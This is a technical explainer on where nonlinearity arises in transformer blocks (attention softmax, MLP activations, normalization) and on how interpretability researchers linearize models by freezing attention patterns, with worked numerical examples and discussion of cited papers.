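# Where the nonlinearity in a transformer block comes from

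## The parts of a transformer block and three meanings of "linear"

A transformer is a neural network that predicts text one piece at a time, and nearly all large language models are transformers. Most of the arithmetic inside one is matrix multiplication, which is linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two inputs is the sum of their separate outputs. Linear operations are easy to analyse, but any number of them in a row amounts to a single matrix, so a deep network needs nonlinear operations in between to do anything more. A transformer consists mainly of repeated units called blocks, with 12 in the smallest version of GPT-2 (a language model that OpenAI released in 2019) and 96 in GPT-3. Each block contains three kinds of nonlinear operation: the softmax that sets attention weights, the activation function in the MLP, and the division by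 a standard deviation in layer normalization.

Researchers who try to reverse-engineer these networks care about the three because a linear computation, unlike a nonlinear one, splits into a sum of contributions, so they can work out how much each earlier word or component added to a prediction. Engineers care because a single matrix takes less compute to run than an MLP, when it can replace one.

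### From tokens to predictions

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in GPT-2). An embedding matrix gives each token a vector, 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every attention layer and MLP adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added, and it does no processing of its own.

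A block is one attention layer followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer moves information between tokens, through several heads that work in parallel; the MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. Writing $x$ for the residual stream and $N_1$, $N_2$ for two normalizations, a block computes

$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(N_1(x)), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(N_2(x')).$$

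Layer normalization rescales a token's vector by its own size. In its original form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean $\bar{x}$ of the vector's $d$ entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ to each entry:

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2 + \epsilon}.$$

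The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\sigma$ is the normalization scale. Most recent open models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean.

A head receives the normalized vectors, here $z$, and computes from each a query $q = W_Q z$, a key $k = W_K z$ and a value $W_V z$. Its output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values at the tokens it can see (token $i$ and those before it), multiplied by an output matrix $W_O$:

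$$\mathrm{head}(z)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V z_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The fraction on the right is the softmax, where $d_k$ is the dimension of a key vector. It turns scores of any size into positive weights that sum to one, and the table of weights $A$ is the attention pattern. Elhage and colleagues separate the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends, from the OV circuit, the linear map $W_O W_V$ that the head applies to the vectors it reads.

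The MLP is a matrix, an activation function $\phi$ that acts on each number separately, and a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} z + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}.$$

In GPT-2, the first matrix expands the vector to four times its length, and $\phi$ is a smooth function called GELU. Many newer models use a gated version, SwiGLU, which computes $W_{\text{out}}(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g z) \odot W_u z)$. It applies SiLU (also known as Swish), the function $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, to one projection of the input and multiplies the result entry by entry with a second projection.

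The last block's output goes through one more normalization and then the unembedding, a matrix that turns each token's vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. A final softmax, outside the blocks, converts the logits to probabilities for the next token. Cross-entropy loss is the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A loss of 3.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

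The position of the normalization matters for everything that follows. In the equations above, it acts on the input of each sublayer (the attention layer or the MLP) and leaves the stream unchanged. This is called pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer normalized after the addition, $N(x + F(x))$, so the stream itself went through the division at every step. Chen and Wei (2026) want to revive that design in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, but they also describe pre-norm as the modern standard. Some open models are exceptions. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* notes that OLMo 2 normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, and that Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after its attention module. In both models, the stream remains an uninterrupted sum.

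### Which steps are linear

A map $f$ is linear if $f(\alpha x + \beta y) = \alpha f(x) + \beta f(y)$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$ and all numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With finitely many coordinates, a linear map is multiplication by a fixed matrix $W$. An affine map adds a constant offset, giving $Wx + b$. If $b$ is nonzero, the map is not strictly linear, but one can always absorb the offset into the matrix by appending a 1 to $x$, and most of the literature calls both kinds of map "linear".

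Most of the block passes this test. The embedding is linear because it multiplies a one-hot vector by a matrix. Subtracting the mean is linear because the mean is a fixed weighted sum of the entries. Multiplying by $\gamma$ is also linear, and adding $\beta$ is affine. The query, key, value and output projections are linear, as is adding a sublayer's output to the stream. The two MLP matrices with their offsets are affine, and so is the unembedding.

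The nonlinear parts are the division by $\sigma$, the activation function and the attention pattern. The attention pattern is nonlinear even before the softmax, because the score $q_i \cdot k_j$ is a product of two linear functions of the input, so doubling $z$ quadruples the score. Researchers usually group this product with the softmax, because holding the pattern fixed removes both. A gated MLP contains a similar product, which would remain without the SiLU. Many large open models also replace the single MLP with a set of MLPs and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The router's choice is another nonlinear step, which GPT-2 doesn't have.

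*Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) explains that without the activation function, an ordinary MLP reduces to $W_{\text{out}} W_{\text{in}} z$ plus a constant. A single matrix of $d^2$ weights could then replace its roughly $8d^2$ weights.

Each of the three nonlinear operations applies an input-dependent multiplier to something linear. For attention, the multiplier is the pattern $A$ and the linear part is $W_O W_V z$. For normalization, the multiplier is $1/\sigma$ and the linear part is $x - \bar{x}$. SiLU is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$ times $x$, and GELU is $\Phi(x)$ times $x$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, uses this form to turn entire models into matrices, one input at a time.

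Having this form does not make a function linear, since any reasonable function that is zero at zero has it. For example, $x^3$ is $x^2$ times $x$. The split is also not always unique. For SwiGLU, Golden treats all of $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_g z)$ as the multiplier and $W_u z$ as the linear part, but one could instead hold $W_u z$ and the sigmoid fixed and let $W_g z$ vary. Both choices give the right output on the given input, but through different matrices.

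### Frozen map, tangent map, best linear fit

Papers with "linear" in the title use at least three different ways to make a nonlinear operation linear. SiLU is simple enough to show the difference with one number. At $x = 1$, its value is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(1) = 0.731$.

The frozen map holds the multiplier at the value it had on one input. Here the multiplier is 0.731, so the frozen map is $0.731x$. At $x = 1$ it gives exactly the right answer, and it has to, because nothing has changed except that a quantity which used to vary is now a constant. Elhage and colleagues introduced the trick for attention: run the model once and record every pattern, then run it again with those patterns in place. In their models, which have no MLPs and ignore normalization, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. (One can also freeze a multiplier at its average over many inputs, at the price of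 exactness on any particular one.)

The tangent map is the first derivative, or Jacobian, and it predicts the effect of very small changes in the input. It includes the effect of the multiplier changing with the input. For a function $m(x)\,x$, the product rule gives $m(x) + m'(x)\,x$, where the first term is the frozen slope and the second is the part that freezing leaves out. For SiLU at $x = 1$, the sum is 0.731 + 0.197 = 0.928. In attention, the extra term comes from the change in the attention pattern, and in normalization it comes from the change in $\sigma$.

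The best linear fit is the matrix and offset that best reproduce the operation's outputs, by least squares, over a dataset rather than at a single input. Suppose the inputs to SiLU follow a standard normal distribution. SiLU equals $x/2$ plus $x(\mathrm{sigmoid}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2})$. The second term has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so it is uncorrelated with $x$ when the inputs are symmetric around zero. The best-fit slope is therefore exactly 0.5. The offset is about 0.207, and the line accounts for roughly 80% of the variance in the output. The fit depends on the dataset, and for normal inputs with mean 1 and the same spread, the slope rises to about 0.82.

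So the same function has a slope of 0.731, 0.928 or 0.5. Each line is good at something different:

| Input | SiLU itself | Frozen map, 0.731x | Tangent map, 0.731 + 0.928(x − 1) | Best linear fit, 0.5x + 0.207 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.707 |
| 1.1 | 0.825 | 0.804 | 0.824 | 0.757 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.731 | −1.124 | −0.293 |

The tangent is clearly the right choice for a small step away from 1, but at −1 it is the worst of the three. Only the best linear fit is close to the true value at −1, though it is slightly wrong even at 1.

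### Why studies can seem to disagree

In a revised version of the same work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden reconstructs the output of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The reconstruction uses one matrix per input token and has a relative error below $10^{-13}$. In *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, Whipp (2026) fitted linear maps to two MLPs of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with the same kind of gated MLP as Llama 3. The maps explained only 4 to 7% of the variance in the output, though Whipp treats these figures as directional only. The two results are compatible because Golden computes a new frozen map for every input sequence, whereas Whipp fits one matrix per MLP to all inputs. Golden's matrices could be exact even if none of a model's MLPs resembled a linear map.

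The word "local" causes similar confusion. Golden's first title calls language models "locally linear", which in most of mathematics would describe the tangent map. Yet Golden states that the frozen matrices hold only at the input itself and fail in its neighbourhood. Golden also correctly reports that multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output. This reveals little about how good the tangent is, because a tangent line also needs its offset. In the SiLU example, the slope times the input is 0.928 times 1, while the output is 0.731, and the offset accounts for the difference.

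*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) uses the tangent, including its offset, to build an affine map for the relation "plays the instrument". The map comes from the Jacobian of the computation that takes the model's vector for a subject, such as Miles Davis, to the vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". A tangent is only guaranteed to be accurate for small changes, and the step from one musician to another may not be small. If the map worked across musicians, that would therefore be evidence of something much stronger than that the computation has a derivative.

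A best linear fit depends on the dataset used to fit it. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to what whole blocks add to the residual stream, then replaced the blocks with them one after another. Each replacement shifted the inputs to later blocks, and after five replacements the fit explained 0.60 of the variance, down from 0.94.

### Capacity and reliance

An operation's capacity for nonlinearity follows from its formula, but how much of that capacity a trained model uses depends on its weights and the input text. For example, SiLU bends sharply around zero but is nearly a straight line between 3 and 5, with a slope a little above 1. If training leaves a neuron's inputs in that range, the neuron uses almost none of its capacity for nonlinearity. Similarly, a head that always attends to the previous token has a constant attention pattern, so its softmax contributes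 no nonlinearity. If $\sigma$ were the same for every token, normalization would divide by a constant.

Whipp compared GPT-2 with Pythia-160m, another small language model. In the second block, the best linear fit explains 95% of the variance of the MLP's output in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia. The two models have the same width, number of blocks and activation function, so their MLPs have the same capacity and the difference must come from training.

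How much a model appears to rely on the nonlinearity also depends on the measure. Whipp's percentages describe how closely a matrix reproduces the MLP's output. Balogh puts the matrix into the running model and measures the change in perplexity, which is closer to what one usually wants to know. The two measures can disagree badly, because even a small error in the output can matter if later layers are sensitive to it. With either measure, one should test the sublayer's own output, because the unchanged residual stream makes any block look more linear. In *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) found linearity scores near 0.99 from one layer to the next, and clearly lower scores once they subtracted the stream.

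*Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different experiment, in which a Llama-style transformer of about 34 million parameters was trained with and without the activation function in its MLPs. Perplexity rose modestly, from 41.9 with the activation function to 43.2 without it. This doesn't show that the first model hardly used its activation function, because the second could learn other ways of doing the same work during training. The second model's gated MLPs also still multiplied two projections of the input together, so they were still nonlinear.

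## How softmax attention departs from linearity

A gated MLP stays nonlinear without its activation function because it multiplies two projections of its input together. Attention similarly multiplies queries by keys to get scores. The softmax turns these scores into weights, which attention then multiplies by the values. Both products contribute to the nonlinearity of attention, so the softmax is only one source of it.

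### One head, step by step

In the smallest GPT-2, each query, key and value has 64 entries, and the head computes them from the normalized vector $z_j$, which has 768. The score $s_{ij}$ of token $j$ for token $i$ is the scaled dot product of query and key that goes into the softmax.

Once the softmax has turned the scores into the weights $A_{ij}$, everything left is matrix multiplication. Write $Z$ for the matrix with one row per token. The values are $Z W_V^\top$, averaging multiplies them by $A$ from the left, and the output matrix multiplies the result from the right:

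$$\mathrm{head}(Z) = A\,(Z W_V^\top)\,W_O^\top = A\,Z\,(W_O W_V)^\top.$$

$A$ mixes rows, so it moves information between tokens, while $W_O W_V$ applies the same map to each row separately. Since the two multiply $Z$ from different sides, they can be applied in either order. Elhage and colleagues write this as $h(x) = (A \otimes W_O W_V) \cdot x$, where $\otimes$ joins a matrix that acts on positions with one that acts on vector entries. They derive it by writing the three steps as $(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_O)(A \otimes \mathrm{Id})(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_V)$, where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, and multiplying the matrices on each side of the $\otimes$ separately.

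Queries and keys also drop out as separate objects, because the score depends only on their product:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{z_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, z_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}.$$

A head's behaviour depends on two 768-by-768 matrices, each of rank at most 64: $W_Q^\top W_K$ for the QK circuit and $W_O W_V$ for the OV circuit.

The two circuits interact only through the number $A_{ij}$, which scales everything that token $i$ takes from token $j$ by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues found that this causes odd mistakes in one-layer models. If a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The OV circuit gives "keep" a fixed contribution that favours both "mind" and "bay", and the current word, "in" or "at", can only scale that contribution.

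Now hold $A$ fixed. For any inputs $X$ and $Y$ and any numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$A(\alpha X + \beta Y)(W_O W_V)^\top = \alpha\, A X (W_O W_V)^\top + \beta\, A Y (W_O W_V)^\top,$$

which is the definition of a linear map. (GPT-2 also has bias vectors in these projections. Since the weights sum to one, the value bias contributes the same constant whatever the pattern is.) Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, accordingly calls an attention layer with a frozen pattern "completely linear". This involves no approximation, and much circuit analysis depends on it. But the frozen map gives the head's true output only for inputs that produce the same pattern.

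### What the scores and the softmax add

The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of $z_i$ and $z_j$ when the other is fixed, but not in the two together. If the raw scores were used as weights, without the softmax, every output would be a sum of products of three input entries, one each from the query, key and value sides. Doubling $Z$ would then multiply the output by eight. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), who look for the directions in a model's vectors that matter for a given task, place the main nonlinearity of attention in two steps, computing the scores and multiplying them with the OV terms.

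Softmax exponentiates the scores, so the ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, $A_{ij}/A_{im} = e^{s_{ij} - s_{im}}$. Each one-point increase in that difference multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, and a difference of 5 points makes one weight about 148 times as large as the other.

Softmax also makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens' scores, because the weights must sum to one. The score itself depends only on that token and the current one. For example, two tokens with equal scores get a weight of 0.5 each. If a third token is added with a score 3 points higher, it gets 0.91 and the other two drop to 0.045 each, although their scores haven't changed.

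### The derivative of a head

Suppose the input vectors change by small amounts $\delta z_j$. A head's output is a product of weights and vectors, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\delta\,\mathrm{head}_i = \underbrace{\sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \delta z_j}_{\text{OV term}} + \underbrace{\sum_j \delta A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, z_j}_{\text{QK term}}.$$

The OV term is the change in what the tokens contribute, with the attention weights held constant. The QK term is the change in the attention weights, with the contributions held constant. The frozen map predicts only the OV term, while the tangent map includes both.

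To get the QK term one needs the derivative of softmax, which is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(a) - a a^\top$ for a row of weights $a$. Written out for one weight, it is

$$\delta A_{ij} = A_{ij}\Big(\delta s_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\,\delta s_{im}\Big).$$

A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than the weighted average of all the rises. Substituting this into the QK term, and writing $u_j = W_O W_V z_j$ for what token $j$ contributes, gives

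$$\text{QK term} = \sum_j A_{ij}\Big(\delta s_{ij} - \sum_m A_{im}\,\delta s_{im}\Big)\, u_j,$$

which is the covariance, under the weights $A_{ij}$, between the changes in the scores and the contributions. This makes it easy to see when freezing is harmless to first order. The QK term is zero if all scores move together, if all the tokens contribute the same vector, or if one token has all the weight.

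A score can change through the query or through the key. Changing token $i$'s own vector alters its query, and therefore every score in its row, while changing an earlier token's vector alters only one score in that row, through that earlier token's key. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) gives the full formula with these two paths labelled separately.

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, use the same split to bound how steep a head can be. Leaving out the output matrix, the norm of the derivative is at most

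$$\|W_V\|\Big(\|A\| + 2\,\|Z\|^2\,\tfrac{\|W_Q^\top W_K\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\max_i \|\mathrm{diag}(a_i) - a_i a_i^\top\|\Big),$$

where $a_i$ is row $i$ of the pattern. The part with $\|A\|$ covers the OV term and the rest covers the QK term. Softmax on its own is never very steep: Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the norm of its derivative cannot exceed 1/2, a value it approaches when two tokens share nearly all the weight equally. But the bound on the QK term also contains the square of the input's size. One factor comes from the values, and the other from the scores, which respond more strongly to a change in one vector when the vector it is multiplied with is large. Over all possible inputs, attention has no maximum steepness. In a pre-norm model, normalization limits the size of $Z$ and so keeps the derivative finite in practice.

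### Two tokens with values 1 and −1

A head that sees only two tokens, with values of 1 and −1, is enough to show what the QK term does. Let $g$ be the first token's score minus the second's. The weight on the first token is $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(g)$, and the output is

$$y = p \cdot 1 + (1 - p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1 = \tanh(g/2).$$

The derivative of $y$ with respect to the first token's score is $2p(1-p)$. The values stay constant here, so the derivative has only a QK term and no OV term. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and about 0.013 when the first score is 5 higher.

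| Score gap $g$ | Weight on first token | Output | Derivative | Tangent prediction from $g = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.987 | 0.013 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 | 0.090 | 0.960 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.920 |
| −3 | 0.047 | −0.905 | 0.090 | 0.880 |
| −5 | 0.007 | −0.987 | 0.013 | 0.854 |

Reversing a gap of 5 changes the output from 0.987 to −0.987, even though the derivative at that gap is small enough to suggest that the scores hardly matter. The tangent map predicts a change of 0.13, about a fifteenth of the true one, and the frozen map predicts no change. Methods that use a derivative to estimate the effect of swapping an activation, such as attribution patching, have the same problem.

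The tangent at equal scores is much more accurate. It predicts an output of 0.5 for a gap of 1, and the true value is 0.462. Taylor is probably right to call the mask, rescaling and softmax "pretty linear" in cases like this. But the description is wrong for softmax in general, since the function in the example is a tanh, a standard activation function in older neural networks.

### Saturation in trained heads

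A softmax is saturated when one token has nearly all the weight. *Echo* (2026) proves that in the limiting case, where the pattern is exactly one-hot (a single 1 and zeros elsewhere), the derivative with respect to the query is exactly zero. A real softmax is never exactly one-hot, because exponentials are always positive, but at a gap of 5 it is already close.

Evenly spread attention is a much weaker guarantee of near-linearity than saturated attention. Yudin and colleagues argue that the gradient also vanishes when a head spreads its weight evenly over many tokens, and with 100 equally weighted tokens the norm of the softmax derivative is only 0.01. But a change in the query moves all the scores at once. Suppose half of those tokens have the value 1 and half −1, and the scores of the first half rise together by a small amount. By the covariance formula, the output moves by half that amount,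 as it did with two tokens. In a saturated head, by contrast, no small change in the scores has much effect.

There is some reason to expect saturation in trained models. In *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026) study a simplified attention head whose output is a value matrix times a softmax, with both the values and the scores trainable. Each token's value is updated in proportion to the token's weight, and its score rises if its value is more useful than the weighted average. A token that starts slightly ahead therefore extends its lead through both updates. They prove that under a logistic loss the weights converge to a one-hot vector, even though many other patterns would fit equally well, and that the remaining weights shrink slowly, with a bound that falls only logarithmically with training time.

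Their model has no queries or keys and a single fixed target, so it cannot capture a head that needs different attention patterns for different inputs. The effect has a counterpart in small transformers that Varre and colleagues trained on a pattern-completion task. An attention sink (a token, often the first, that absorbs most of a head's weight) appeared with softmax, but not with sigmoid or linear attention trained without normalized weights.

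Both regimes occur in large trained models. Nair took attention scores from GPT-2 and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, perturbed them slightly, and recorded the largest response of the softmax across all heads, layers and tokens. On one set of 100 prompts, the largest response was 0.4999 for GPT-2 and 0.4995 for Qwen3, close to the theoretical limit of 0.5. So at least some rows lie in the steepest region, though a maximum doesn't show how many. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that saturation, the other extreme, was 1.40 times as frequent on text the model had memorised as on other text in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as frequent in GPT-2-XL. How flat the softmax is therefore depends on the text as well as the weights.

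Flat heads can also behave very differently from one another. One head might always put its weight on the first token, while another puts its weight on the most recent name. Both are saturated, and both have a QK term near zero on nearly every input. The first head's pattern never changes, so a single linear map describes it on every input. The second head switches between linear maps as the text changes, which is about as nonlinear as attention can be. Telling them apart requires comparing attention patterns across inputs, because the derivative at one input doesn't depend on where the head would attend in a different text.

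### Does only the MLP add curvature?

Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, distinguishes attention from the MLP more sharply than the discussion above does. The paper is mostly about rank collapse, the tendency of attention layers stacked without residual connections to make all the tokens' vectors alike. Cirrincione argues that residual connections generically prevent this without help from the MLP, and proposes that the MLP's role is instead to add curvature. According to the paper, a stack of attention layers with residual connections is locally affine around any input, so no combination of attention and residual connections can produce the curvature that GELU adds.

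Every differentiable map has a linear first derivative by definition, so the premise is true but not specific to attention. Cirrincione's proof would still work with a GELU MLP in place of the attention layer, because $x + \mathrm{MLP}(x)$ is also smooth. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that $x^2$ has no curvature. Curvature depends on second derivatives, which the proof collects into an error term without computing them. For attention they are not zero, and in the two-token example the second derivative at a gap of 1 is about −0.18.

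The argument also conflates the frozen map with the tangent map. In the proposition, Cirrincione attributes the local affine map to frozen attention weights, but the proof uses the product rule and keeps the derivative of the weights, which gives the tangent map. The tangent map includes the QK term, but we can't infer from its linearity in the perturbation how quickly it changes from one input to the next.

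Attention layers can produce directions outside the span of the original token vectors, although the same work also claims that no stack of them can. Averaging by $A$ stays within the span, but multiplication by $W_O W_V$ can leave it, even with a frozen attention pattern. One of the work's own proofs contains a counterexample to its claim. In that proof, only one token in the input has a nonzero vector, but after an attention layer with a residual connection, the tokens' vectors generically span two dimensions.

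There is a more direct refutation, which predates the argument by more than two years. Huben and Morris (2023), in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads*, prove that an MLP neuron with the SiLU activation function is exactly an attention head. Suppose the neuron's input is $x$. Let the token attend only to itself, with a score of 0, and to an added "bias token", with a score of $-x$. The weight on itself is then

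$$\frac{e^0}{e^0 + e^{-x}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(x).$$

If the token's own value is $x$ and the bias token's value is 0, the head's output is $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, which is SiLU. The construction only approximates the standard GELU function, with an error of at most about 0.02.

*Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that two layers of softmax attention, with only linear maps around them, can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded domain. The main building block is a head that approximates a straight line clipped below at $a$ and above at $b$, which is a more general version of ReLU. The head's values contain $p$ evenly spaced numbers between $a$ and $b$, and its scores make the softmax put almost all its weight on the number nearest to the target. The output therefore follows the line in steps from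 $a$ to $b$, and is nearly constant on each step, as in the two-token example. The error is at most $(b-a)/p$, plus a small amount because the softmax doesn't fully saturate.

*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the requirement for universal approximation to one layer with one head. These proofs show that attention has this capacity, but they use weights chosen by hand, so they are not evidence that trained heads do anything similar.

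Cirrincione also makes the weaker claim that attention cannot generate nonlinear features as efficiently as an explicit activation function. This may well be right for heads of the usual shape. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons in each block, and Huben and Morris's construction needs one head per neuron, along with an unusual mask that hides every token except the current one and the bias token. But each of those heads has an internal dimension of 1 and needs hardly more stored weights than the neuron it replaces. Efficiency is a separate question from curvature, and the first derivative doesn't settle it either.

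An MLP can transform a single token's vector nonlinearly, whereas softmax attention is nonlinear only when a token can attend to at least two tokens. The first token of a GPT-2 prompt can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and every attention head is exactly linear in that token's normalized input.

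## Freezing attention patterns in circuit analysis

For every token after the first, a head's attention weights vary with the text, so researchers who want a linear map have to hold the weights fixed. They usually do this with the two-run method of Elhage and colleagues. They save every head's attention pattern on the first run, then impose the saved patterns on the second while changing something else, such as a token or the output of an earlier head.

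Freezing attention patterns separates two effects that an ordinary deletion experiment combines. Deleting a head's output changes the values that later heads read, but it also changes their queries and keys, so they may attend to different tokens. With frozen patterns, only the change in the values remains. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) reports similar results from deleting heads with and without frozen patterns, which suggests that little of the deleted heads' effect ran through later attention patterns in those experiments.

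A researcher can also run the model once and differentiate, treating the patterns as constants. This computes the OV term of the derivative and drops the QK term. In an attention-only model without normalization, the frozen map is linear, so its derivative is the same everywhere. Differentiating then gives the same answer as a second run with the frozen patterns, however large the change.

### Expanding a model into paths

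With the patterns fixed, an attention layer multiplies the residual stream by $\mathrm{Id} + \sum_h A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h$, where $W_{OV}^h$ is short for head $h$'s $W_O W_V$ and the identity carries the old stream forward. A two-layer attention-only model is therefore a product of four factors, with the embedding $W_E$ on the right and the unembedding $W_U$ on the left:

$$T = (\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_2} A^{h_2} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_2}\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id} + \sum_{h_1} A^{h_1} \otimes W_{OV}^{h_1}\Big)(\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_E).$$

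Elhage and colleagues multiply this out, which turns a product of layers into a sum of paths from the input tokens to the logits:

$$T = \underbrace{\mathrm{Id} \otimes W_U W_E}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h} A^{h} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E}_{\text{single heads, both layers}} + \underbrace{\sum_{h_1, h_2} A^{h_2}A^{h_1} \otimes W_U W_{OV}^{h_2} W_{OV}^{h_1} W_E}_{\text{chains of two heads}}.$$

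The direct path moves nothing between positions, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each single-head term describes what one head copies from the input tokens straight to the prediction. In a chain, a second-layer head passes on what a first-layer head has moved. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition because the information travels through the values. The product $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$ is itself an attention pattern, with positive weights that sum to one in each row, so they call the chain a "virtual attention head". For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token form a virtual head that reads from two tokens back.

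With two layers of 12 heads each, the sum has 1 direct path, 24 single heads and 144 chains. Each further layer multiplies the number of paths by 13, so an attention-only model with GPT-2's 12 layers would have about 23 trillion. The expansion remains exact, but it helps only if most of these paths are negligible.

The patterns in the formula also have a history. The model computed $A^{h_2}$ from a residual stream to which the first layer had already written. If $x_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $u_i^h$ is the output of first-layer head $h$ at that token, a second-layer score is

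$$s_{ij} \propto \Big(x_i + \sum_h u_i^h\Big)^{\!\top} W_Q^\top W_K \Big(x_j + \sum_h u_j^h\Big).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives terms in which a first-layer head shapes the query (Q-composition), the key (K-composition), both, or neither. These terms do not appear in the expansion of the logits, where $A^{h_2}$ is treated as a table of numbers.

### Measuring the importance of chains

Elhage and colleagues wanted to check whether the chains in their two-layer model mattered in aggregate. One can't delete a virtual head in the usual way, because the model never computes its output separately. They solved this by running the model several times:

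1. Run the model normally and save all attention patterns.
2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but write zeros to the residual stream in its place. Record the loss.
3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, but write the output saved in step 2. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, each time writing the outputs saved in the run before.

In step 2, the logits come from the direct path alone, and every head reads only embeddings. The saved outputs are therefore exactly the single-head contributions, and step 3 measures the loss with these added to the direct path. In step 3, the second-layer heads read a stream that includes the first layer's output. Writing their new outputs in step 4 adds the chains, which are the only remaining paths in a two-layer model. The fall in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of the paths just added.

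The chains had a small effect. Elhage and colleagues concluded that analysis of this model should focus on the direct path and the single heads, especially those in the second layer, though they added that chains may matter more in larger models. They later found a bug in a separate measurement, which used heads' weight matrices to estimate how strongly they compose. The corrected diagram shows more composition than the original. The bug affected only that diagram, so the loss measurements are still valid.

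Every run after the first uses the true patterns, so the result covers only V-composition. Elhage and colleagues stress that it doesn't measure composition through queries and keys, which can be important. For example, the induction heads in their own model depend on K-composition to continue repeated sequences. If the current token has appeared before, an induction head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises that token's probability. It can find the right position because a first-layer head copies each token's information one position forward, which gives the induction head keys that carry information about the preceding token.

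The term-importance analysis attributes the resulting prediction to the second-layer head's single-head term. It doesn't count the first-layer head's contribution through the frozen pattern, so that head could look dispensable even if the whole mechanism would fail without it.

### "Aunt Sally" and the missing explanation

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) freeze attention patterns in full language models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They also freeze the normalization scales and replace the MLPs with transcoders. For each prompt, they draw an attribution graph whose nodes are mostly active features (learned directions that often match a recognisable concept). The edges are the linear effects of one feature on another. An edge between two positions in the text passes through attention heads, whose patterns are held constant.

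Ameisen and colleagues give Haiku the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which it completes with "Sally". Their graph correctly shows strong edges from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. It doesn't show that the heads attended to that token because "Aunt" came before it and is also the current token. Ameisen and colleagues concede that earlier methods could explain this behaviour in two-layer models, so in this respect their graph explains less than those methods did.

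The frozen map is also a poor guide to what would happen if the prompt changed. Replacing the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" would remove the match that led an induction head to attend to "Sally", but the frozen model would keep the head's attention the same.

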